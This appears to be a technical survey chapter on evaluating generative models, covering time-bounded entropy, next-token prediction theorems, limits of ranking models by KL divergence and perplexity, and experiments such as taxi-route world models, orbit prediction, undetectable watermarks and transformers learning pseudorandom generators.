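When the entropy is unknown, a model with a very large error can have the same loss as a perfect one. Suppose Nature generates million-bit documents, drawing a new 128-bit key k for each and setting bit i to F(k, i), where F is a strong pseudorandom function. The key determines the whole document, so the entropy is at most 128 bits, or 0.000128 per bit of text. A model that gives every bit a probability of ½ has a loss of 1 bit per bit of text, and its KL divergence is at least 999,872 bits per document. If Nature instead chose each bit by tossing a fair coin, the same model would have the same loss and be perfect.

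No better efficient model exists. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so it can give a probability of 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰ or more to at most 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰ strings. A truly random string is one of these with probability at most 2⁻²⁰. If an efficient model saved 20 bits out of the million on a share of Nature's documents noticeably larger than 2⁻²⁰, checking for that saving would be an efficient test that distinguishes F from coin tosses.

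Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define measures of information for observers with limited computation in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider programs that can both sample from a distribution and compute its probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the sum of its length and its average loss on the data. The length of this program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure such an observer can learn. Its average loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random to that observer.

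The n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator provably has polynomial-time entropy of more than n − 2 − nε bits, where ε is the largest advantage of any efficient test. If ε is below one in a million, each of Nature's million-bit documents has a polynomial-time entropy of over 999,997 bits, although its true entropy is 128 bits. The epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, so an efficient learner has almost nothing to learn.

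Anyone who knows F can generate perfect documents by drawing keys. But that generator can't efficiently compute the probability of a given document, so it has no loss for an evaluator to measure.

Better training could therefore remove the part of the extra loss above the time-bounded entropy, but no efficient model could remove the rest. An evaluator doesn't know how large each part is, because training a network gives only an upper estimate of the lowest loss an efficient program could achieve.

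In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule, in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. For rule 30, the loss did not fall. Yet the starting row determines the final one, so the true entropy is 0, and a short program can compute the answer with 3,072 table look-ups. A flat loss curve may show only that this kind of network did not learn the rule.

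### Changing the order of the data

The entropy of a pair of strings doesn't depend on which string comes first, but the loss an efficient model can achieve may. Let f be a one-way permutation and x a random n-bit string. If x comes first, the model's loss is n bits on x and zero on f(x), which it can compute from x. If f(x) comes first, the loss is n bits on f(x), and the model must then invert f to predict x. Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy is higher in the second order, by an amount that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. They also trained a network on eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe to be one-way. The network's loss reached the true entropy in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse.

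An evaluator can expose a model's error by finding a second model with lower loss. Every model's loss is an upper limit on the entropy of the data, whatever order the model reads it in. So if the second model's average loss is 30 bits lower on the same documents, the first model's KL divergence is at least 30 bits. Failing to find a better model doesn't put an upper limit on the KL divergence, as the secret-key documents show.

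### How a successful test lowers the loss

Low loss may still guarantee that a model passes tests, even if it doesn't show that the model is close to Nature. Yao's theorem turns a test that distinguishes a distribution from uniform into a predictor of the next bit. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a related result for language models, in which a test that distinguishes the model's output from Nature's can be used to build a model with lower loss.

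Their tests read some real text followed by k more tokens, which are either the real continuation or one that the model generated. Unlike the linear tests of the previous section, these tests can therefore examine how the model continues from its own output, for up to k tokens. The advantage α is the rate at which the test outputs 1 on the model's continuations minus the rate on real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents. (If the difference is negative, swap the test's outputs.)

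The improved model makes the continuations that the test dislikes less likely. Let d(s) be the test's output on a continuation s. The new probability is

Q′(s) = Q(s) · e^(−α·d(s)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After a given piece of text, let a be the rate at which the test outputs 1 on the model's continuations, and b the rate on real ones. The reweighting reduces the average loss, in nats, by

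−αb − ln Z ≥ α(a − b) − α²/2

The inequality follows from ln Z ≤ Z − 1 and e^(−α) ≤ 1 − α + α²/2. The average of a − b is α, so the average saving is at least α²/2 per block of k tokens.

The new model can't reweight overlapping blocks all at once, so it divides the text into separate blocks. At least one of the k possible starting places for the first block gives an average advantage of α or more. Even with incomplete blocks at the ends of a document, the loss falls by at least α²/(4k) per token.

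With α = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 0.00025 nats per token. The actual saving can be larger. Suppose the test always outputs 1 on 30% of the model's continuations and 20% of real ones. The reweighting lowers the model's rate to 27.9% and saves about 0.009 nats per block, or 0.0009 per token.

So if no model can have a loss more than 0.00025 nats lower, no 10-token test has an advantage above 0.1. In practice, the developer needs to rule out a larger improvement only within a limited class of models. Suppose a network has the lowest loss of any network of its size, and the best network of the next size up improves on it by less than ε²/(4k). Then the developer can conclude, without knowing of any particular test, that no test in the family has an advantage above ε. If one did, combining it with the network would produce a larger network with a bigger improvement.

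At most 4k ln V/ε² sizes can fail this condition, where V is the number of possible tokens. This is because a model that makes all tokens equally likely has an extra loss of at most ln V nats per token, and each size that fails reduces the loss by more than ε²/(4k). For single bits, with k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2,772. Cao and Vempala choose the first size at random from a range ten times as long as this limit, so with probability at least 0.9 the developer has to train only two networks.

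### What the theorem requires

The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed number of values as memory. The tests must also be recurrent networks, with at most ℓ nodes and running time τ. The resulting model has on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes, regardless of document length. With tests of 1,000 nodes and the values above, the procedure uses between 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹³ nodes.

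The running time is much worse. To reweight a block, the network goes through every possible continuation of k tokens, and each further reweighting multiplies the time again. The bound for a fixed vocabulary is τ·(k2ᵏ)^(O(k/ε²)). In the single-bit example, the network's time limit is more than 10¹³⁶⁰⁰ times the test's running time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 10, a single reweighting would involve about 10⁴⁷ continuations.

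The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on Nature's distribution. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and the loss may stop falling only because the training method is stuck. So the theorem explains why lower loss tends to help a model pass tests, but a developer can't use it to certify a particular trained network.

Cao and Vempala give an example in which the huge running time is probably unavoidable. As in Fortnow and Vohra's example, each document contains the product of two large random primes, followed by the primes, so a next-token model has to factor the product. If factoring is hard on average, the total variation distance between Nature and any efficient next-token model is at least 0.99 once the numbers are large enough. A fast test can detect the difference by multiplying the proposed factors. An efficient model can therefore have nearly the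 lowest loss any efficient model can achieve and still fail an efficient test. Writing the primes before the product would remove the difficulty.

**Half of a model's documents can be nonsense.** The tests always start from real text, and the advantage is averaged over positions. Suppose a model tosses a fair coin before each document and writes either a document drawn from the true distribution or nonsense. It gives every real document at least half its true probability, so its extra loss is at most 1 bit (0.69 nats) per document. For documents of 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.00007 nats per token.

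Cao and Vempala also prove that a k-token test has an advantage of at most √(kκ/2), where κ is the KL divergence per token in nats. So every 10-token test has an advantage below 0.02 against this model, even with unlimited computation. Given some real text, the model continues it correctly. But when it generates whole documents, half of them are nonsense, so a test that recognises nonsense has an advantage of ½.

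### Which measures a finite sample can rank

Evaluators often only need to choose the better of two models. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) ask when a finite sample of real data is enough to make this choice. They call a measure of error *strongly evaluable* if some score computed from the sample picks, with high probability, a model whose error is at most ε above the other's. The sample size may depend on ε and the required confidence, but not on Nature.

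The largest advantage in a test family is strongly evaluable if the family has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of data points on which the tests can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For VC dimension D, the required sample size is on the order of D log(1/ε)/ε², apart from a term for the confidence. The family of all 10,000-bit tests has a VC dimension of at most 10,000, because producing every pattern on D points requires at least 2ᴰ tests. Even with enough samples, finding the best test in the family may take too long.

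If the VC dimension is infinite, an evaluator can still rank models roughly. The chosen model's largest advantage is at most three times the other's, plus ε, and Aiyer and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a factor below 3. The family of all tests, for which the largest advantage is the total variation distance, is one example. A method that goes back to Yatracos (1985) needs just one test:

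1. Let the test output 1 on data that are more likely under model 1 than under model 2. It is the best test for telling the models apart, so its rates on them differ by exactly their distance.
2. Measure the test's rate on real data, and choose the model whose rate is closer.
3. Suppose this picks model 1, and model 2 is at distance D from Nature. Model 2's rate is within D of Nature's, so model 1's is too.
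4. The two models are then at most 2D apart, and model 1 is at most 3D from Nature.

The sample is needed only to estimate one rate, so its size doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. Measuring the total variation distance itself would take a far larger sample. But no distance exceeds 1, so the guarantee holds trivially if both models are more than ⅓ away from Nature. The comparison can therefore identify a good model if one of the two is good, without establishing that either is.

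**Rare events can determine the KL divergence.** Aiyer and colleagues prove that no finite sample size is enough to rank models by KL divergence, even to within a constant factor. The same is true of the Rényi divergences, a related family of measures based on powers of the ratio P(x)/Q(x). In their construction, two models assign the same probability to a common outcome but swap the probabilities of two rare ones. Suppose these probabilities are one in a million and e^(−10,000,000) times that, and Nature matches one of the models. The other model's KL divergence is about 10 nats. But a sample of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of containing neither rare outcome, and such a sample can't distinguish the models. Making the outcomes rare enough creates the same problem for any larger fixed sample size.

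Capping the effect of rare events doesn't always solve the problem. The *coverage profile* is the probability that Nature produces something at least N times as likely under Nature as under the model. Let N be 2, and suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.45. If the true probability is 0.9, the ratio is exactly 2, so the outcome counts and the profile is 0.9. If the true probability is 0.8999, the ratio is just under 2 and the profile is 0, although a sample could hardly distinguish the two cases. The profile can be evaluated if the ratios stay away from N and no possible outcome is too rare.

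Log loss can also rank models in the wrong order. *Perplexity*, which developers often report, is the exponential of the average log loss, so it gives the same ranking. Aiyer and colleagues prove that a model with a better perplexity can be much further from Nature in total variation. For example, the model that writes nonsense half of the time is at distance ½, but its extra loss is at most 0.69 nats per document. A second model is nearly perfect except on 1% of documents, perhaps those in a rare dialect, where it loses an extra 0.1 nats on each of 10,000 tokens. That is 1,000 nats for each such document, or about 10 nats averaged over all documents. The second model is only about 0.01 from Nature, but its perplexity is worse than that of the model that writes nonsense.

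Evaluating a model on real documents shows how much probability it fails to assign to them, but not where that probability goes instead. Perplexity still ranks models reliably by total variation if at least one of them gives every outcome a probability within a factor of 1 ± Δ of the true one, where Δ is on the order of ε². For ε = 0.1, that means errors of around 1%. The evaluator has to assume that a model meets this condition, because the loss doesn't show whether one does.

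### Comparing two models by likelihood

Gao and Sun (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, nevertheless use KL divergence to compare models, and give a confidence interval for the difference. Their method relies on the fact that both models face the same Nature, so the unknown entropy cancels:

KL(P‖Q₂) − KL(P‖Q₁) = average of log Q₁(x) − log Q₂(x)

The evaluator computes this difference for each of n real data points, takes the average, and estimates its standard error as √(V/n), where V is the variance of the differences. Estimating the KL divergence of one model is much harder. For d-dimensional continuous data, Gao and Sun cite a best possible error on the order of n^(−2/d). In ten dimensions, halving that error takes 32 times as much data, while halving the error of the comparison takes four times as much. Gao and Sun also prove that, within a broad family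 of smooth divergences, only KL allows this cancellation.

Comparing two models on the same data can reveal small differences. In the earlier reweighting example, the new model's loss is lower by an average of 0.0090 nats per block. With 1,000 blocks from separate documents, the standard error is 0.0013, so the improvement is clear. Finding a better model is harder than confirming that it is better.

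Gao and Sun applied the method to four sizes of the language model GPT-2, treating each line of a Wikipedia-based test set as one data point. The smallest model's average log-probability per line was between 67.8 and 71.6 below the largest's. A version of the largest model that stored its numbers in 16 bits differed from the original by between −0.008 and 0.002, so the test showed no significant difference. By the earlier argument about better models, the smallest model's KL divergence is at least about 67.8 per line. The comparison gives no upper limit on the largest model's KL divergence.

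This method is consistent with the theorem that no finite sample size is enough to rank models by KL divergence. Gao and Sun fix Nature and the two models, and let the sample grow. They assume that the data points are independent, that the evaluator can compute both models' probabilities, that neither model gives probability 0 to anything Nature produces, and that V is finite. Their interval is then accurate for large enough samples, but the size needed depends on Nature and the models.

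The example with two rare outcomes meets all these conditions. In a sample of 10,000 draws, however, every difference is usually 0, so the estimated variance is also 0 and the interval contains only 0, even though the true mean difference is 10 nats. With 100 million draws, about 100 would be rare outcomes, and the standard error would be about 1 nat.

An evaluator can fix a sample size in advance if the differences in loss between two models have a known limit. Developers can impose one by replacing each next-token distribution with 99% of itself plus 1% of the uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is then at most 15.4 nats, and the average loss rises by at most about 0.01 nats. If both models have this limit and documents have 1,000 tokens, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 175,000 documents are enough to estimate the average difference to within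 0.1 nats per token with 95% confidence, whatever Nature is.

Even a reliable comparison doesn't measure how far the better model is from Nature. Suppose one model of the secret-key documents gives every bit a probability of ½, and another gives each 1 a probability of 0.6. The first model's loss is lower by 0.029 bits per bit, and a few documents are enough to confirm this. But the first model's KL divergence is still 0.9999 bits per bit.

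## Experiments in which the truth is known

Researchers can see a model's error directly if they choose Nature themselves, or if they know a fact about Nature that a correct model must reproduce. They can then check which tests detect the error.

### Counting duplicate faces

Arora and colleagues' theorem left open whether ordinary training ever produces a generator that passes its discriminator with only a limited list of images. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, investigated this by counting duplicates. By the birthday bound, a generator with N equally likely images starts to repeat itself after roughly √N draws. Two generated images almost never match in every pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates:

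1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any of them shows the same image twice.
4. Repeat with new batches.

If about half of the batches contain a duplicate, the generator produces roughly s² different images.

The generators were trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a well-known design at the time, batches of about 400 faces were enough, which implies about 160,000 different faces. (The more exact birthday formula gives about 115,000.) Another design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million. Real faces vary in features, hair, expression, pose and lighting, so there should be far more than a million. Arora and Zhang could see the error without knowing the true distribution of faces, because they knew it was much more varied.

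Arora and Zhang found that the duplicated images were clearly different from the closest training photographs, so the generators were not copying their training data the way the memoriser does. The number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This fits the theorem, in which the list has to grow with the discriminator, although Arora and Zhang describe their trial as crude.

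Estimating the number of images from duplicates assumes that the images are about equally likely. Suppose that a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other. A batch of 20 then has a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice, so the estimate would be only about 400 images. A single face with a probability of 0.42% would produce duplicates in half of all batches of 400. An evaluator could recognise this case, because the same face would keep appearing. Arora and Zhang reply that such a concentration would itself be a fault in the generator. They found such a fault in a model of bedrooms, where 43 of 900 images contained the same pattern of noise. Among the clean images, even the most similar didn't look alike.

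Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most image generators, and some reproduce their training images. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, prompting it with the captions of 350,000 images that were repeated many times in its training data. They found near-copies of 109 of those images. Copying on that scale would hardly affect a test on ordinary samples.

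Kadkhodaie and colleagues then trained pairs of diffusion models on face photographs, with no photographs shared within a pair. With small training sets, each model reproduced its training photographs. With 100,000 photographs each, the two models turned the same starting noise into nearly the same new face. This is good evidence that they had stopped memorising, but weaker evidence that they had learned the true distribution, because two networks of the same design may make the same errors.

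### A street map learned from taxi routes

Nobody can write down the correct distribution for faces. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a case where the rules are fully known, a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction.

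There were three sets of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. The networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest data set had 4.7 billion tokens.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their preferred next turns were legal. When they wrote whole routes between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. So even a test that uses the complete street map to check whether a single route is possible has an advantage of only 0.01 to 0.04.

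Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned the rules of a game, as an example from Vafa and colleagues shows. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because hardly any positions have a full column. Two positions may allow the same next moves, with no difference in which moves are legal until hundreds of moves later. A model whose set of possible next tokens is *always* exactly right has recovered the rules, but one that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering them.

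Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. For their *compression* score, they took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For their *distinction* score, they took routes that lead to different situations and checked whether the model allows the continuations that are possible in one but not in the other. For the last column of the table, they replaced 10% of the model's turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, always leaving a valid way to the destination.

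| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A correct map would score 1.00, or 100%, in every column.

The compression score is strict. A pair of routes fails if the model allows even one of the sampled continuations after one route but not after the other, and a continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A small error in a probability near that limit can therefore make the whole pair fail. The detour results are harder to dismiss. At a detour rate of 1%, only 66% of the routes from the shortest-path model were valid. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and about 68% of routes of that length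 would contain no detour, so a single detour was apparently enough to make almost any route invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their program kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

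For the models trained on shortest paths, these failures don't necessarily mean that the learned distribution was wrong. A shortest path never contains a detour, so the training distribution doesn't determine what should follow one. A model could match that distribution perfectly and still make illegal moves after a detour. This explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk model, because its training data could contain any legal route. That model handled detours well but still treated half of the equivalent pairs differently.

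An evaluator who wants to use a model for rerouting therefore has to test it on detours. Like the medical board with query access, the evaluator chooses the inputs instead of waiting for them to occur. With 10% detours, checking one route against the map distinguishes the shortest-path model from a correct one with an advantage of about 0.94.

### Orbits with and without a law of gravity

A model may also predict very well in its original task but help little with a related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' positions. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1% of the spread in the positions.

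The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small amount of data) to predict a new quantity, the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit the model's predictions on a larger set of 10,000 solar systems. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law in every sample.

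In experiments with the board game Othello, a network trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that such models learn only what their training task requires, which here was enough about the board to predict legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit result partly on how the original model represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its symbol had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

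Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made long predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could see:

- With two positions, a linear readout of the network's internal values gave the force with an R² of about 0.999.
- With 100 positions, the readout of the force was worse, at about 0.9, but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit were available with an R² of about 0.998.

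The short context leaves the network little choice. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

so a network that sees only two positions has to work out something close to the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along the curve, as Kepler did before Newton.

The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions, so an evaluator who compared the two networks on predicted orbits would choose the one with the worse representation of force. For a single planet around a fixed sun, though, the ellipse isn't wrong, because both descriptions give the same orbits. They differ only in new situations, such as when a second large body comes close. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a model will do in new tasks, not whether its distribution over orbits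 is correct. Liu and colleagues used a simpler data set than the original and looked for forces inside the network instead of repeating the fine-tuning, so their result explains the earlier failure but doesn't fully overturn that finding.

### A hidden change to a language model

Developers can also make a model wrong on purpose, in a way they fully understand. In *watermarking*, a developer changes how a model produces its output so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the output. The original model serves as Nature, and the watermarked version is the incorrect model.

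*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a watermark as *undetectable* if no efficient test without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if the test can choose its prompts based on earlier answers. The paper constructs such a watermark for any language model, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

A simplified version for a model that writes bits works as follows. Ordinarily, if the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p. The watermarked version uses the same p, but computes

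u = F(k, r, i)

where F is a pseudorandom function with values between 0 and 1, k is the secret key, i is the bit's position and r is a passage that the model has already written in this response. The passage r itself comes from ordinary random numbers.

Without r, the same key would give the same "random" numbers every time, and anyone could expose the watermark by sending the same prompt twice and getting the same answer. The scheme starts watermarking only once the response contains enough randomness to make a repeated r extremely unlikely. It measures this randomness as −log of the probability that the model gave to the text so far. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the scheme does not watermark it.

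As in the secret-key example, an efficient test that detected the watermark would also distinguish F from a truly random function, which would give fresh random numbers for every new r. The watermark therefore can't make the text noticeably worse by any measure of quality that a computer can calculate efficiently.

Someone with the key can recompute every u and give each bit a score, −ln u if the bit is 1 and −ln(1 − u) if it is 0. For text written without the key, the average score is 1. For watermarked text, a short calculation gives

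average score = p(1 − ln p) + (1 − p)(1 − ln(1 − p)) = 1 + H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the bit in nats. The detector doesn't need to know the prompt or p. If p is 0.1 for every bit, the average is 1.325. Over 1,000 bits, the total is about 1,325 for watermarked text and 1,000 for other text, and chance typically moves either by less than 40. A detector that outputs 1 when the total is above 1,150 makes either kind of mistake less than once in 10,000 tries. Its advantage is above 0.999, so for that key the total variation distance between the two versions is above 0.999 as well.

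This is a version of the secret-key example that a developer could deploy. The developer deliberately built the error and can prove its size, whereas in an ordinary model nobody would hold the key.

### Watermarked images and a trained classifier

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) applies the same idea to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which starts from 16,384 random numbers drawn from a bell curve and gradually turns them into a picture. Each number is equally likely to be positive or negative. The watermark keeps the random sizes but chooses the signs with a *pseudorandom code*, a keyed method that produces random-looking strings of plus and minus signs. To detect the watermark, someone with the key runs the generator approximately backwards to recover the signs and checks them against the key. This recovers most of the signs but not all, so the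 code has to tolerate errors.

The detector recognised every unaltered watermarked image in the trial at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is an advantage of about 0.99 on a single image.

To see whether a test without the key could do the same, Gunn and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 7,500 ordinary and 7,500 watermarked images. It eventually classified all of its training images correctly, but it had memorised them, and on new images it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. For every other watermark in the trial, the same classifier classified all new images correctly.

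It learned several watermarks, including Gaussian Shading, which came with a proof of "lossless performance". The proof covers only a single image under a fresh random key. In practice, every image uses the same key, so all the starting numbers lie in one fixed region and the images resemble each other more than they should. The change can therefore be detected from many images under one key, even though it can't be detected from one image under an unknown key.

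The classifier's failure on the new watermark is much weaker evidence than a proof. Gunn and colleagues warn that their settings fall short of what the proof requires, and that nobody should rely on them where undetectability is critical. The key in their main experiments consists of secret groups of three positions whose signs are related. There are about 733 billion possible groups of three among the 16,384 positions, few enough for a computer to search. An evaluator who recovered the signs from enough images could look for groups in which the product of the three signs is the same unusually often. With groups of two, there are only 134 million to check, and Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that fast attacks exist in that case. The classifier, which saw only pixels, apparently found no such pattern. Chen and colleagues' four discriminators failed in the same way on Goldreich's generator.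 *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) cites a cryptanalysis of this family of codes that Wang and colleagues presented in August 2026.

### Networks trained to predict random numbers

Random-number generators give a cleaner measure of what trained networks can detect, because researchers can make them harder in small steps. Many programs use generators that are fast but not designed to resist an attacker. The simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last:

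next = (a × current + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on unseen values of a and c. When m was the same in training and testing, the networks succeeded for m up to 2³², and the number of earlier outputs they needed grew roughly as m^(1/4). When m was also new, they still worked for m up to 2¹⁶, but less accurately.

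The researchers could also see how one network predicted the numbers. If m is a power of 2, the lowest bit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on. The network goes back by the largest power of 2 that fits into the sequence so far and copies from that number the bits that must have repeated. Its accuracy therefore jumps at each position that is a power of 2.

*Permuted* congruential generators hide this pattern by shifting, rotating and combining the bits, and revealing only part of the result. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained a network to predict these generators' outputs for m up to 2²². The network needed about ½√m earlier outputs to be right at least 90% of the time, which is 128 outputs for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². With m = 2²², each output has 11 bits, so a random guess has a 1 in 2,048 chance of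 being right. A test that checks one such prediction therefore has an advantage of about 0.9.

These generators are small. The networks succeeded on permuted generators with a state of 22 bits and linear ones with 32 bits, whereas permuted generators with 49 bits and linear ones with 88 bits pass BigCrush, a demanding collection of conventional statistical tests. A generator with a 22-bit state also repeats its sequence after about four million outputs, which a long enough test would detect without any training. The networks' success is impressive because they needed so few outputs and were not given a or c.

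The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, is a permuted generator with m = 2¹²⁸. If the same rule held at that size, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. But a conventional attack that Bouillaguet and colleagues published in 2020 recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs, using at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires a and m, which the networks were not given. If a network trained on this generator failed to predict its outputs, that would be no evidence that efficient tests fail.

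The result can also depend on how the network is trained. For m = 2²⁰, a network that started from random weights predicted the 640th number with only 4% accuracy after 75,000 training steps. A network of the same design that had first learned a smaller generator, with m = 2¹⁸, learned the larger one within the same number of steps. An evaluator who had tried only random starting weights would have reported that the network couldn't detect the generator.

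A network can also fail for reasons other than being too simple. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can carry out the algorithm of the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. According to *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026), anyone who has seen 624 of its outputs can predict the rest with a fixed formula, and the networks that researchers have trained for this only learn to imitate that formula, so they need to receive the right earlier outputs. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographic generators, for which nobody has such a formula, to future work.

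### When there is no correct answer to compare

The most revealing tests in these experiments relied on knowing the truth, which was a street map, a law of gravity, a secret key or a formula. Nobody has an equivalent for human writing. The scores Vafa and colleagues developed for Manhattan apply to worlds with a finite list of states and known rules. The researchers leave worlds with unknown rules to future work.

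An evaluator who knows only part of the truth can still find errors in a model. For example, two chess games can reach the same position through different orders of moves, and an evaluator can check whether a model treats them alike without knowing the best next move. For the duplicate test, the evaluator needs to know even less, only that real faces are varied. Tests of this kind can't rule out errors, however, because a model's outputs can be consistent and varied and still be wrong.

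The experiments also don't show how common such errors are. The researchers chose cases where an error would be visible, and most of the networks learned from a single kind of artificial data. Shortening the context from 100 positions to two changed what a network learned about orbits, so a result about one network is a poor guide to another. The taxi experiment, for example, doesn't show whether a much larger language model has an equally incoherent picture of Manhattan or a better one.

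An evaluator can try to measure a test's power by planting errors in a copy of the model and counting how many the test finds. This gives a detection rate only for the kinds of error the evaluator thought of planting. In the watermark trial, an evaluator who planted only the older watermarks would have found that ResNet18 detected all of them, and might have concluded that an image ResNet18 couldn't tell from an ordinary one had no watermark.

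## Deployed generators tested by people and by classifiers

Even without a formula or a street map to check against, an evaluator can train a new network on real and generated data and see whether it learns to separate them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe this *classifier two-sample test* in five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of real and generated examples and label them.
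2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Calculate how often guessing would give an accuracy at least this high.

If both samples came from the same distribution, each answer would be right with probability ½. On 10,000 held-out examples, accuracy would then have a standard error of half a percentage point and would exceed 50.8% about 5% of the time.

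The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. Suppose the classifier answers "real" for a share r of the real examples and a share g of the generated ones. Its accuracy is

½r + ½(1 − g) = ½ + ½(r − g)

so its advantage, r − g, is twice its accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 75% therefore shows that the distance is at least about 0.5.

A classifier accuracy of 50% puts no upper bound on how far the model's distribution is from the real one. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* that the test can wrongly give 50% with too few samples or a poorly chosen network.

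A GAN's discriminator is a classifier of the same kind, but it may have come to focus on particular flaws while training alongside the generator. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore trained new classifiers to test GANs that produced images of bedrooms and faces. These classifiers almost always told generated images from real ones, even for the GANs whose pictures looked best, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. So generated images might differ from real ones only in such details.

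### Faces reduced to a few pixels

Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, removed detail from real and generated images until classifiers could no longer separate them. Their main data were 70,000 photographs of faces at 256×256 pixels, which they compared with 70,000 images from each of three generators trained on the same collection: StyleGAN2 (a GAN), VD VAE (a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them) and a latent diffusion model.

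For each kind of degradation, they trained up to three classifiers from scratch on 112,000 images and tested them on another 28,000. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier.

| What the classifier received | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 16×16 pixels | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| 4×4 pixels | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| A single pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
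| Edges only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| A map of the parts of the face | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
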